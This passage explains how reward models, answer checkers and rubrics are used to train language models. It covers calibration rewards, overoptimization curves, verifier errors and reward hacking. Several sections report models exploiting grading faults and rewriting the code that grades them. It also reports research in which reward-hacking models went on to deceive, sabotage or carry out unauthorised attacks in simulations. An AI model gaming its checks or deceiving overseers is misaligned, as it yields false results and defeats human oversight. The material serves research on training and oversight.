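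The reward must score both correctness and confidence. If it scored only confidence, a model could avoid any penalty by giving an answer it knew to be wrong and stating a confidence of zero. Some other ways of scoring confidence have the same flaw even when correctness is also rewarded. With a logarithmic penalty, which has no upper limit, an honest answer with a 60 per cent chance of being right would average −0.07, less than the 0 for a deliberately wrong answer given with zero confidence.

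Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions about sets of documents, after removing some or all of the relevant documents from two-thirds of the sets. To measure calibration error, they grouped answers by stated confidence and averaged the gap between confidence and accuracy.

| Reward | Accuracy, trained task | Calibration error, trained task | Accuracy, six other tests | Calibration error, six other tests |
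|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Correctness and confidence | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The model trained only on correctness had a calibration error of 0.37 and was wrong 37 per cent of the time, the same match it would show if it claimed to be certain of every answer. Its stated confidence was no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. It was better calibrated than the base model on the trained task, apparently because it was right more often, not because it had learned to express uncertainty. On the other tests, where its accuracy hardly changed, its calibration got worse.

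The confidence reward nearly eliminated the error on the trained task with little loss of accuracy. Asking the correctness-only model to analyse its own uncertainty reduced its error only to 0.34, so most of the gain came from the reward. On the other tests, the error was 0.21, about half the base model's but still large. Stated confidence is still more flexible than a fixed penalty, because a developer can decide after training to show only answers above 50 per cent confidence in one product and above 90 per cent in another.

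### Doubt under a reward model

A reward model has no fixed score for "I don't know" and learns from people's choices how much to reward doubt. People tend to prefer answers that express no doubt. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reports that a reward model gave plain statements an average score of 4.03, statements with added expressions of certainty 0.82 and hedged statements −1.86. The human preference data showed a similar bias against hedging, but emphatic certainty was also slightly more common in the rejected responses. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) attached different confidence scores to identical responses. Reward models consistently favoured the version with the higher confidence score, whether the response was good or bad.

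Newer reward models also favour confident answers. *One Bias After Another* tested five, including the Skywork model that led RewardBench 2, and all of them scored a wrong answer higher when it was stated directly than when it was hedged. Adding "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" before the right answer reduced the models' accuracy at choosing it over a confident wrong one by an average of 22.6 per cent.

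Labellers have good reason to dislike hedging, since needless doubt makes a right answer less useful. But the preference does harm when the reward model also applies it to wrong answers. *One Bias After Another* describes a partial remedy. The researchers identified the direction in each reward model's internal activity that separated hedged answers from direct ones, and removed it. Afterwards, the reward models preferred direct answers when they could identify the right one, and hedged answers when they could not. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* instead retrains the reward model to correct its bias towards high confidence.

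Developers can also train a reward model to favour refusals on questions beyond the policy's knowledge. Wei and colleagues tested one such method, reinforcement learning from knowledge feedback. When Llama answered from memory, this method produced 34.7 per cent wrong answers and 40.4 per cent abstentions, compared with 57.8 and 21.5 per cent for ordinary RLHF. The three-way reward produced more right answers and fewer wrong ones than either method, though the comparison depends on how well the researchers trained each reward model.

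With either grader, the developer chooses how much credit "I don't know" gets, by setting a number in a checker or by deciding which responses labellers should prefer. But someone has to find out which questions the policy can't answer in order to credit "I don't know" only on those, which usually requires known answers.

Training a chatbot to state its confidence accurately depends even more on known answers. Nobody can tell from a single response whether "I'm 70 per cent sure" is accurate, because that depends on how often the model is right when it says so. A labeller can judge only whether the doubt sounds reasonable, and a policy trained on such judgements may learn a modest tone without learning when it is likely to be wrong. A checker compares each stated confidence with whether the answer was right, and over thousands of questions the squared penalty is lowest when the stated confidence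 matches how often the model is right. Training has no known answer for the user with a three-day headache, so a developer has to rely on calibration carrying over from questions that do have one. In the experiment by Damani and colleagues, the calibration error was seven times as large on unfamiliar tests.

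## What happens when a model learns to score well without answering well?

A policy that learns to sound modest, rather than to express doubt when it is likely to be wrong, can earn reward without giving better answers. This is called reward hacking, and it is possible to some degree with any grader because a score is only a proxy for the quality a developer wants. The harm depends on how far training optimizes the policy for the score and on what kind of mistakes the grader makes.

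### Rise and fall under a reward model

Researchers have to measure quality many times during training to see the score diverge from the true quality, which is expensive if people do the judging. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a model as the judge instead. They treated the scores of InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model as the truth. This "gold" model picked the better response in 100,000 pairs, and they used 90,000 of its choices to train smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then trained a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each smaller model, without a KL penalty.

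The policy's reward, which came from the small models' scores, kept rising as training went on. Its score from the gold model rose at first, then peaked and fell.

Gao and colleagues measured how far the policy had moved from its starting point as d, the square root of the KL divergence. One formula fitted the gain in gold score well, except very close to the start:

gain = d(α − β log d)

Here α and β are constants fitted to the results, and this β is unrelated to the strength of a KL penalty. The position of the peak follows in three steps:

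1. The slope of the curve is α − β − β log d.
2. The slope is zero when log d = α/β − 1, so quality peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1).
3. At that distance, the bracket in the formula equals β, so the best gain is βd.

The whole gain disappears when log d reaches α/β, at a distance about 2.7 times that of the peak. With α = 1 and β = 0.5, quality would peak at a distance of 2.7 with a gain of 1.36. With β = 0.4, it would peak at 4.5 with a gain of 1.79. Gao and colleagues found that a larger reward model had almost the same α but a lower β. A better grader therefore hardly speeds up early training, but the policy can train against it for longer before quality falls.

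For quality to fall, the reward model's mistakes have to get worse as the policy's responses become less like those in the comparisons. A bias towards length can work this way, as Gao and colleagues point out. It does little harm while longer answers are better, but it misleads training once responses grow past the point where extra words help. Simple noise in the reward model can't explain the fall. Suppose the score is the true quality plus independent noise, and both follow normal distributions with the same spread. Half of any apparent gain is then real and the other half is noise that training has selected for, so the policy still improves, but by less than its reward suggests.

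A KL penalty did not solve the problem in these experiments. It acted like stopping training early, and at any given distance from the starting model, the gold score was no higher with the penalty than without it. The researchers warn that this result may depend on their settings. A larger policy, with 6 billion parameters, gained less than the smaller one, but its gold score peaked at almost the same distance.

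### What later work added

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) applied the curve to DPO and similar methods, and it fit reasonably well. With GPT-4 judging quality, the curve's typical error was half that of a simple quadratic. Adding a correction for length to the training objective did not prevent the decline in quality and may have made it worse.

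Gao and colleagues found no simple rule for how the amount of comparison data affected results, except that reward models learned almost nothing from fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) repeated the design with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons. The best gain in gold score grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. If it followed this rule exactly, a 500-fold increase from 600 comparisons to 300,000 would raise the gain by only 40 per cent. A plain logarithm fitted almost as well for the smallest reward model, but even under that rule the gain would not quite double.

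Aouad and colleagues' theory also suggests that the policy's KL divergence from its starting point should grow no faster than the logarithm of the number of comparisons, because training beyond that limit risks exploiting the reward model's mistakes. They selected or reweighted stored responses and did not train a policy, so this advice still needs a test in reinforcement learning.

In both sets of gold-model experiments, a model's scores define true quality. Gao and colleagues point out that this leaves out another source of error, the difference between what labellers choose and what people want. A policy trained with a reward model that matched its labellers perfectly could still learn to give answers people don't want.

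### Random mistakes by a checker

DeepSeek kept neural reward models out of its reasoning training for fear of reward hacking. Answer checkers also accept some wrong responses, though many researchers have treated them as safe from reward hacking. Gupta and Joshi cite a survey which argues that a policy can't trick a compiler or a proof checker. The effect of a checker's mistakes on training depends largely on whether the policy can cause them.

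A random error is equally likely to affect any right response, or any wrong one, whatever the response contains. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, showed that the effect of such errors depends mainly on one number:

J = 1 − false-positive rate − false-negative rate

Suppose a checker accepts 10 per cent of wrong responses and rejects 20 per cent of right ones. A right response then earns 0.8 on average and a wrong one 0.1. The difference is 0.7, which equals J, whereas a perfect checker would give a difference of 1. GRPO divides this difference by the standard deviation of the rewards, which the errors also change. These are the resulting gaps in average advantage between right and wrong responses:

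| Checker | J | Policy right half the time | Policy right one time in ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes no errors | 1 | 2.00 | 3.33 |
| Accepts 10% of wrong responses, rejects 20% of right ones | 0.7 | 1.41 | 1.86 |
| Accepts 20% of wrong responses, rejects 10% of right ones | 0.7 | 1.41 | 1.58 |

When J is positive, the checker rewards right responses more often than wrong ones, and the theory predicts that training will reach the same accuracy as with a perfect checker, but more slowly. At J = 0 the reward carries no information, as when Shao and colleagues assigned rewards by coin toss. When J is negative, the checker rewards wrong responses more often, and accuracy falls. Rad and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model on Python problems with artificial errors added to the checker, and learning changed direction at J = 0, as predicted.

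False positives lowered the final score more than false negatives in that experiment. With J at 0.3, Gupta and Joshi report a final score of 16.0 when most errors were false negatives and 14.6 when most were false positives, compared with 20.8 for clean rewards. The last column of the table suggests this is because most responses to hard problems are wrong, so accepting a share of them adds more noise than rejecting the same share of the few right ones.

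In real runs, noisy rewards can also lower a model's final score, not just slow its learning. Some models tolerate a lot of noise. In one study, researchers reversed the rewards for 40 per cent of the questions, which gives a J of 0.2, and Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72.0 per cent on MATH-500, compared with 75.9 per cent with correct rewards. But Llama 3.1 8B collapsed when they reversed only 30 per cent, where J is 0.4 and the theory predicts slower learning. In another study, which used a KL penalty and runs of fixed length, random errors lowered the models' scores by between 0.2 and 30.7 points.

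A KL penalty can make the loss permanent, because training then balances the penalty for moving the policy against a smaller difference in reward. The earlier example used raw rewards, a starting success rate of 10 per cent and a penalty strength of 0.5, and the success rate at the optimum was 45 per cent. With J = 0.7 it would be 31 per cent, and longer training would not raise it.

### Mistakes the policy can learn to produce

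A systematic grading error depends on something in the response, such as its format or a particular word. The policy controls what it writes, so it can learn to trigger the error or avoid it. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, tested this by adding faults to a perfect checker for sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. They trained two base models on about 32,000 sums and measured their accuracy on 500 new ones. Before training, Qwen3-1.7B-Base was right 20.6 per cent of the time and OLMo 3 7B 16.2 per cent, with the same sampling settings as in training.

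| Planted fault | Qwen3-1.7B-Base, accuracy after training | OLMo 3 7B, accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts a random half of wrong answers | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects a random half of right answers | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects right answers in one common format | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10 per cent of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any response with a word typical of worked solutions | 64.3% | 54.3% |
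| Accepts any response with a word typical of code | 0.6% | 2.0% |

When the checker rejected one format, the policies learned to avoid it with almost no loss in performance. When it accepted near misses, they improved for a while and then stopped improving. By about step 50, the checker was accepting nearly every response, so the responses in a group earned the same reward and training had no difference between them to reinforce. The policies never learned to distinguish a close answer from an exact one because the checker didn't measure that difference.

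Rewarding the word typical of code did far more harm than rewarding the word typical of worked solutions, because of the behaviour that came with it. The policies wrote code they could not run and made up its output, rather than just adding the word to good solutions. The checker accepted whatever number appeared. The word typical of worked solutions came with mostly sound arithmetic, so rewarding it held the policies back without destroying their abilities.

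Egashira and colleagues then trained OLMo with 51 other planted phrases, one per run. For each phrase, they measured how often it appeared before training and whether responses containing it were more accurate than average. Common phrases that went with wrong answers tended to cause a collapse, while phrases that went with right answers usually caused a plateau. Rare phrases that went with wrong answers became even rarer and did little damage. The outcome therefore depends on both the fault and what the model already tends to write. The researchers also repeated the main experiment with a model that had already learned to follow instructions. This model never produced the word typical of code, and that fault had no effect.

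A checker's initial error rate was a poor predictor of the outcome. In one test, the researchers halved the range of near misses the checker accepted by accepting only those on one side of the right answer. The new checker made fewer mistakes at first, but the results were worse, especially for OLMo. A one-sided fault may lead a policy to consistently overestimate or underestimate.

Wrong rejections were much safer than wrong acceptances, even in an extreme case. One checker rejected every answer in English, so at first it rejected almost all the right ones. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese and OLMo to get past the language detector, and both then improved at arithmetic. Ordinary wrong rejections still limit performance. When Xu and colleagues used a small language model to recover right answers that a rule-based checker had rejected, the final score rose from 51.8 to 54.5 per cent.

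### Faults in real graders

Huang and colleagues saw a trained judge fail during training on mathematics problems. They trained some policies with the rule-based checker alone and others with a small language model rechecking the answers it rejected. To track true accuracy, they had GPT-4o mark responses to 1,000 training problems at each checkpoint. One of the small models had been trained specifically to check answers and had done very well on fixed sets of responses. Around step 450, its rewards began to diverge from GPT-4o's verdicts, then accuracy dropped and training collapsed. Training with the rule-based checker alone remained stable. In separate tests, simple patterns unrelated to the answer fooled judges of this type in up to 77.9 per cent of cases.

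Gupta and Joshi report that adding a language model to the rules in this study gained 2.3 points but increased training time by about a quarter. A developer who uses only rules gives up some accuracy for a checker that is harder to game.

Other judges have failed more completely. In one study that Gupta and Joshi describe, 94 per cent of a policy's outputs became the same short opening with no solution after it, and the judge approved them. In another, five of ten runs on mathematics problems collapsed, mostly into empty responses. Neither judge checked that there was an answer to assess. Researchers prevented the collapses by training the judge on the failures they had found, but a new search found other inputs that the retrained judge wrongly accepted 9 to 31 per cent of the time.

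Checking programs can also leave something important unmeasured. In one benchmark, a model must infer a general rule from labelled examples, but the checker tests only whether the response gives those examples the right labels. After RLVR, models often listed the labels without stating a rule, in one case on up to 74 per cent of the hard tasks. A stricter checker, which required the response to hold for an equivalent form of the problem, almost eliminated the difference between reward and true success.

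The risk is greater when a model can alter the program that grades it. In one experiment, two of eight models learned to do this through reinforcement learning alone. In a related test, the researchers first fine-tuned six models on examples, 1.2 per cent of which contained cheating. Two of the six began to cheat within 100 steps, and their true success rate collapsed. Another team found that Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model, cheated in 99.9 per cent of its attempts and solved 1.2 per cent of the problems. The team then identified a pattern in the model's internal activity that accompanied cheating, and they reduced the advantage of responses that showed this pattern. Cheating fell to 24.9 per cent of attempts, and the share of problems solved rose to 12.0 per cent.

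Many grading faults never teach a model to score well without answering well. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026), Gupta and Joshi trained three families of models on a set of Python exercises, with weak tests and with stricter ones. They found that the weak tests raised the reward during training by about 8 points but left accuracy on new problems almost unchanged. Close to half of the undeserved reward went to programs with real bugs, yet such programs did not become more common, even over 800 steps. The weak tests still favoured correct programs on average, and the models apparently learned no general way to write incorrect ones that passed.

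Gupta and Joshi find the same pattern across their 58 studies. Random errors mostly slow learning, and faults that the policy can't trigger do limited or gradual damage. Plateaus and collapses come mainly from false positives that the policy can learn to produce. This pattern supports DeepSeek's preference for rules in reasoning tasks, since rules that compare answers mostly err by rejecting correct ones. It also suggests that replacing rules with a judge is dangerous only when the policy can find the judge's false positives.

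The evidence for this pattern is narrow. Of the 46 studies that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model, few policies had more than 32 billion parameters, and most tasks were mathematical. The few comparisons between model families suggest that results depend on the model. Llama 3.1 8B collapsed under random noise that Qwen tolerated, but it resisted cheating after the fine-tuning that led two Qwen models to cheat. Gupta and Joshi also found no training studies of the graders used for long agent tasks, an increasingly common use of reinforcement learning.

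### When hacking grows

Two papers from late 2026 examine why a false positive spreads in some runs and dies out in others. Li and colleagues had shown with their multiplication problems that a wrong answer fared better when more problems accepted it. Part of the explanation is simple arithmetic. Suppose the checker accepts a particular wrong answer on a share u of the prompts, and the policy is equally likely to give that answer to any of them. If a share V of all the policy's responses pass the check, the wrong answer has an advantage of 1 − V where the checker accepts it and −V where the checker rejects it, before any division by the standard deviation. Its average advantage is

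u(1 − V) − (1 − u)V = u − V

Training therefore makes the wrong answer more likely when u is greater than V and less likely when u is smaller. A wrong answer that passes on 60 per cent of prompts has an average advantage of +0.1 while the policy passes half of its checks, and −0.2 once the policy passes 80 per cent. The same mistake can therefore become more common early in training and less common later.

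This calculation leaves out several effects and did not predict the exact final level of hacking in the experiments. But the number of prompts on which the checker accepted the same wrong answer explained 43 per cent of the variation in hacking, compared with 12 per cent for the false-positive rate. Two repairs that removed the same number of checker errors led to true accuracies that differed by up to 38 points. Li and colleagues advise developers to look first for wrong answers that the checker accepts and the model already gives on many prompts.

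In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) ask when reward can rise while correctness falls. This happens when the loss from a larger share of wrong responses among those accepted outweighs the gain from accepting more responses. For example, if acceptance rises from 60 to 80 per cent while the wrong share of accepted responses rises from 10 to 40 per cent, right responses fall from 54 to 48 per cent of the total, even though reward rises by a third.

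Moya and colleagues show that accepted errors, meaning wrong responses that score well, can reinforce themselves, because they contribute more to each update as they become more common. The outcome also depends on how an update to one kind of response affects the others. An update that makes right responses more likely relative to rejected ones may favour accepted errors even more, which speeds up hacking. If the update favours right responses over accepted errors, it can outweigh the self-reinforcement and make hacking decline.

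### Detecting the gap

A developer who looks only at the reward can't detect any of this, and more detailed records of training don't help. Moya and colleagues prove this by comparing two cases. In one, every response the checker accepts is right, and in the other, some are wrong. The rewards and updates are the same in both, so a monitor that relies on them can't tell the cases apart. The proof applies only when the monitor has no other information about correctness, and a person can get such information by reading some of the responses. Moya and colleagues therefore had some of the accepted responses audited and used the resulting labels to correct the updates. In tests that included a language model, this reduced accepted errors and raised the share of right responses.

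Egashira and colleagues tried a similar remedy, switching to a perfect checker at regular intervals. Using it for one step in ten prevented most plateaus, but preventing a collapse required using it for one step in two. Even then, the policies usually kept the behaviour that triggered the fault and learned to combine it with correct arithmetic.

It may be possible to spot a dangerous checker before training starts. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) built a task whose true reward they could compute exactly. A 4-billion-parameter model had to explain why a set of written rules allowed or blocked an AI agent's action. Because the rules form a program with only 124,416 possible inputs, the researchers could work out which facts had affected each decision. They based the true reward on whether the model's explanation cited the right facts.

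Training with this exact score raised it from 0.731 to an average of 0.871 on new sets of rules. A second checker tested only whether the cited facts were enough to determine the decision. Training with it raised the reward to 0.940, but the true score fell to 0.667. The checker did not test whether each cited fact mattered, and the model had begun to cite many that did not. A third checker tested only whether the model named the right decision. The model could already do that, so 137 of the 150 steps gave it nothing to learn from, and the true score ended at 0.714.

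Before training, Arunkumar and colleagues had tested each checker on prepared explanations, recording how often it preferred the worse of two and whether its scores were too generous on average. The checker that looked only at the decision preferred the worse explanation half the time, and the one that ignored irrelevant facts did so 21 per cent of the time. The second checker did more harm despite its lower error rate. It was too generous about something the model could easily do more of. These measurements, together with a short trial of how often the reward reached its maximum, predicted which kind of failure each checker would produce.

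The harm from the over-generous checker appeared in all ten repeat runs. Its size varied too much to predict, and in three runs it was small enough to be chance. The audit also needed explanations with known true scores, which are much easier to produce for a small set of rules than for open-ended requests.

### Spread to other behaviour

Learning to game a grader can also change how a model behaves in other situations. In an experiment Anthropic reported in November 2025, researchers gave a pretrained model hints about how to manipulate its rewards, then trained it on real programming tasks. According to The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie*, models that learn to cheat like this can also deceive and sabotage without being trained to, and forbidding the cheating more strictly made this worse. IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise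 Reward'* reports that RLHF on ordinary conversations restored good behaviour in conversation but not in tasks where the model acted as an agent. Preventing the cheating worked better, as did more varied safety training. Telling the model that the cheating was acceptable almost eliminated the blatant misbehaviour, perhaps because a model that cheats with permission is not learning to defy instructions. Anthropic now does this when it trains Claude. In a later project, *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, a model trained to hack its rewards carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations to improve its score, while the version without that training never did.

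## Can a trained grader be tied to known answers or written criteria?

Reward hacking is easiest when a grader has little to compare a response with. Developers can give a trained grader a correct answer or a list of criteria, or they can rephrase the task so that a program can mark the answer. These methods let developers check responses to requests that a rule-based checker can't handle, but a neural network still makes some of the judgements.

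### Comparing free-form answers with a reference

Rule-based checkers do badly outside mathematics, where right answers come in many forms. Ma, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *General-Reasoner*, describe a physics question about pushing a box. The stored answer was 4.9 joules and the response gave 4.9 newton-metres, which is the same amount of work. A rule-based checker rejected the response. The researchers trained a small reference-guided grader to accept such answers, in three steps:

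1. They collected questions from the web that came with human-written answers, and used a language model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, to pick out about 1 million with short answers that could be checked.
2. Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote eight solutions to each question. The researchers dropped questions on which all eight were wrong or all eight were right, and many easy mathematics problems, which left about 230,000.
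3. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on these solutions and on Gemini's verdicts. It receives the question, the reference answer and the final answer from a response, writes some reasoning and ends with "true" or "false".

In a sample of 50,000 answers that Gemini had judged right, the small grader accepted 78.7 per cent and the rule-based checker 22.2 per cent. The sample contained no answers that Gemini had judged wrong, so it can't show how often either one accepts wrong answers, which is usually the more dangerous error in training.

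The two graders produced much more similar policies. After 120 steps of training from Qwen3-4B-Base, the policy trained with the small grader scored 60.1 per cent on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test across many subjects, and the one trained with the rules scored 58.1 per cent. Their average mathematics scores differed by only 0.4 points. Training with a checker that rejects most right answers still reinforces the right answers it accepts, as long as it seldom accepts wrong ones.

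Such a grader is useful partly because it lets developers train on more kinds of question. When Ma and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter model on all subjects instead of mathematics alone, it scored 66.6 per cent on MMLU-Pro instead of 64.8, and averaged 53.9 on mathematics instead of 48.6. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on all subjects also did better on MMLU-Pro, but slightly worse on mathematics.

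A developer with reference answers may not need a separate grader. *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers* (2025) trains the policy to write reasoning that raises the probability the policy itself assigns to the reference answer. This saves the memory a grader would need and removes a network that the policy could learn to exploit. On MMLU-Pro and several other tests, the trained models matched or beat models trained with a grader. But the method depends on one wording of the reference answer, so it suits short answers much better than essays.

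### Turning an open question into a choice

There is no single correct condolence letter to check against, but a developer can store two letters and record which one is better. Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Extending RLVR to Open-Ended Tasks via Verifiable Multiple-Choice Reformulation*, used about 20,000 pairs of responses from preference datasets. They gave the policy the request and both responses in random order, and asked it to reason and then put A or B in a box. A program checked whether the boxed answer matched the stored choice.

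The check is exact, but the stored choice is still a labeller's preference. If labellers favoured longer letters, the policy learns to choose them too. With only two options, the policy is also right half the time by guessing. The task trains the policy to judge responses, much like a generative reward model, and developers hope the policy will also learn to write better ones.

Training on choices alone made the policy's responses collapse to a very short length. Zhang and colleagues therefore added a small amount of ordinary training with a reward model, on about 1,000 prompts and with a weight of 0.1. They compared the combination with reward-model training alone, using the average score on seven tests of chat, writing and instruction following:

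| Starting model | Before training | Reward model alone | Choices plus reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B (reasons first) | 32.7 | 37.5 | 40.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B (reasons first) | 29.0 | 29.0 | 31.3 |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct (replies at once) | 35.4 | 37.9 | 38.4 |

The first row overstates the benefit of the choices, because the two methods also used different prompts. When both used prompts from the same source, the gain over the reward model was 1.75 points instead of 3.3. Extra preference data can't explain the whole result, since training the 14-billion-parameter reasoning model on the same pairs with DPO raised its average only to 33.8. But a better reward model might have narrowed the gap. The method also did little for the model that replies at once.

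### Scoring with a rubric

A rubric divides the quality of a response into criteria that a grader can judge one by one. Each criterion has a weight, which is negative if it describes a fault. With m = 1 for a criterion that the response meets and m = 0 for one it doesn't, the usual reward is

reward = (sum of weight × m over all criteria) / (sum of the positive weights)

A response that meets every positive criterion and has none of the faults scores 1. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Rubrics as Rewards* that an ordinary answer checker is a rubric with a single criterion, given a weight of 1.

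Their training data includes a question about how much sodium bicarbonate to give in the first four hours to a 65-kilogram patient whose blood is dangerously acidic. The reference answer gives a total need of 780 milliequivalents (a unit of dose) but recommends starting with about 150, because correcting the acidity too quickly is risky. The table applies the rubric to two invented responses, one that recommends 150 without explaining why and one that recommends the full 780.

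| Criterion | Weight | Recommends 150 | Recommends 780 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the right formula | 5 | Met | Met |
| Recommends about 150 over four hours | 5 | Met | Not met |
| Explains why the first dose is only partial | 4 | Not met | Not met |
| Shows the calculation of 780, then notes the lower dose | 3 | Met | Not met |
| Uses the patient's weight and blood results accurately | 3 | Met | Met |
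| Interprets the patient's base deficit | 2 | Not met | Not met |
| Fails to mention the risk of correcting too quickly | −1 | Met | Met |
| Total | | 15 | 7 |
| Reward (total divided by 22) | | 0.68 | 0.32 |

A response with no merits and one fault would score below zero. Some developers prevent this by awarding points for each fault the response avoids and dividing by the sum of the weights' absolute values. The first response would then score 16/23, or 0.70. For any single prompt, one score is a linear function of the other, so GRPO computes the same advantages from both.

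A developer can give the grader the whole rubric and ask for one rating from 1 to 10, instead of adding up separate verdicts. The developer then doesn't have to choose exact weights, but the score is harder to explain.

### Whether rubrics train better models

Most of the evidence comes from medicine, which has a large set of expert rubrics. HealthBench, a test from OpenAI, contains 5,000 health conversations. According to *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), 262 physicians in 60 countries helped develop it. *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026) explains that HealthBench's rubric weights run from −10 to 10 and that a single response can score below zero.

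Gunjal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on about 20,000 medical prompts and, separately, 20,000 science prompts. Language models wrote a rubric for each prompt from its reference answer, and GPT-4o-mini graded the responses. When the grader was given the rubric, the trained model's HealthBench score was up to 31 per cent higher, in relative terms, than when the grader rated responses from 1 to 10 with no guidance. On GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice science test, the relative gain was up to 7 per cent. The GPQA gain is smaller but more convincing, because GPT-4o-mini also graded HealthBench, so a policy that had learned to write responses GPT-4o-mini rates highly would have scored well there. Using one generic rubric for every prompt worked poorly.

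A smaller experiment separated the effect of the rubric from that of the reference answer. The researchers trained on 3,500 HealthBench prompts and tested on 1,000 others:

| Source of the reward | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Overall rating, no reference | 23.9% |
| Overall rating against a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubric written by a model without a reference | 32.0% |
| Rubric written by physicians | 34.8% |
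| Rubric written by a model from a reference | 35.9% |

A reference answer alone gave most of the improvement. Gunjal and colleagues say that even the weakest rubric method clearly beat the reference answer, but its lead was only 0.3 points. Rubrics did best when their writers had medical knowledge, either their own or from a reference.

In a further experiment, removing the negative criteria left the score unchanged at 37.2 per cent. The researchers suspect that the model writing the rubrics could not foresee which mistakes a policy would make. Listing what a good answer contains is easier than listing all the ways an answer can go wrong.

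Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*, extended the idea to ordinary requests. For each of 130,000 instructions, they had small models write responses of varying quality, then asked a larger model to list the ways these responses could fail and turn them into yes-or-no questions. The larger model scored responses on each question from 0 to 100. Where a program could also check a requirement, such as the number of times a letter appears, they averaged its result with the model's score.

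They used the scores to choose the better response in each pair and trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the pairs with DPO, so their result doesn't directly test checklists as rewards for new responses. Training with the checklist improved the model on all five tests. On InFoBench, which measures how many of an instruction's requirements a response satisfies, the score rose from 78.1 to 84.1 per cent. When the same judge scored responses without a checklist, training lowered the InFoBench score to 76.1, which is good evidence that the checklist helped.

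The results don't fully support the title's claim about reward models. One of the two reward models did much better than the checklist on AlpacaEval, and the other came within 0.6 points of it on InFoBench. Both reward models lowered the average score on IFEval's checkable instructions, while the checklist raised it. Both were also older models, and one of them, ArmoRM, gave far worse chat results than a newer reward model in experiments by Bhaskar and colleagues.

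### Partial credit

A rubric gives credit to a response that is only partly right. *Soft-SVeRL* (Dash, Clavier and colleagues, 2026) analyses when this helps. Suppose a condolence letter has to stay under 150 words, name the colleague and avoid the word "loss". A letter that meets only two of these conditions would score 0 under an all-or-nothing check and 0.67 under a checklist, and the partial score gives the policy something to learn from.

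Averaging also reduces random error. A single yes-or-no verdict has a standard deviation of at most 0.5. If a grader makes independent errors on ten criteria, the standard deviation of the average is at most 0.16. Real errors are seldom independent. A fluent response may mislead the grader on several criteria at once, and then averaging helps less.

The disadvantage is that an incomplete response can still score well. A response that meets nine of ten criteria scores 0.9, even if the one it misses is answering the user's question. Viswanathan and colleagues saw a version of this in early experiments, when their model sometimes wrote an overview of a response instead of the response. To prevent this, they added a criterion to every checklist, with the highest possible weight, that required the response to address the request directly, without unnecessary material, and in a suitable tone.

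Dash and colleagues found that checklist rewards raised IFEval scores by up to 11.1 points. A program scores that test, so the policy could not have gained by exploiting the mistakes of the language model that graded it in training.

### How good the grader has to be

A rubric can contain dozens of criteria, and a training run produces many thousands of responses, so grading is expensive. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, from September 2026, tested whether developers need to pay for the best grader. The researchers trained Qwen3 models with up to 8 billion parameters on medical, legal and financial questions, using up to 12 different graders. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro then scored the trained policies. They compared two inexpensive choices with the best grader tested in each setting:

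| Choice of grader | Saving in grading cost | Average shortfall | Share of possible improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 26B throughout | 98.8% | 1.0 point | 95% |
| Cheapest with at least 80% accuracy | 99.7% | 2.7 points | 82% |

The savings are relative to grading with the three large models. Claude Opus 4.6 cost about $133 to grade responses to 1,000 health tasks, and Gemma 4 26B cost $0.45. The researchers never trained a policy with the three large models because it would have cost too much, so the experiment can't show how much better such a policy would be. They also picked Gemma 4 26B after seeing how well the policies trained with it did. A developer choosing in advance could pick a worse grader, and in one medical setting the cheapest acceptable grader lost 6.2 points.

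A grader's agreement with the large models only imperfectly predicted its usefulness. GPT-OSS-20B agreed with them more closely than Grok 4.20 did, yet in one pair of 8-billion-parameter policies, the one trained with GPT-OSS-20B scored 0.37 and the one trained with Grok 4.20 scored 0.46. GRPO compares responses to the same prompt, so a grader that wrongly accepts one criterion in every response does no harm. A grader that makes fewer errors can do more damage if those errors change which response ranks higher.

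Training with a very weak grader could make a model worse. The smallest model trained ended well below its starting score when LFM2 24B was the grader. The 8-billion-parameter model also fell below its starting score when an untrained copy of itself did the grading, even though that copy agreed with the large models about as well as Gemma 4 26B did on the hard medical tasks.

The danger grows when the grader changes along with the policy. Dash and colleagues used a single network for both, so training could raise the reward by making the network a more lenient grader. By step 400, the network's IFEval score had fallen from 73.9 to 55.1 per cent. They reduced the problem by also training the network to grade labelled examples correctly and penalising it for accepting everything.

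### Two ways a rubric reward can fail

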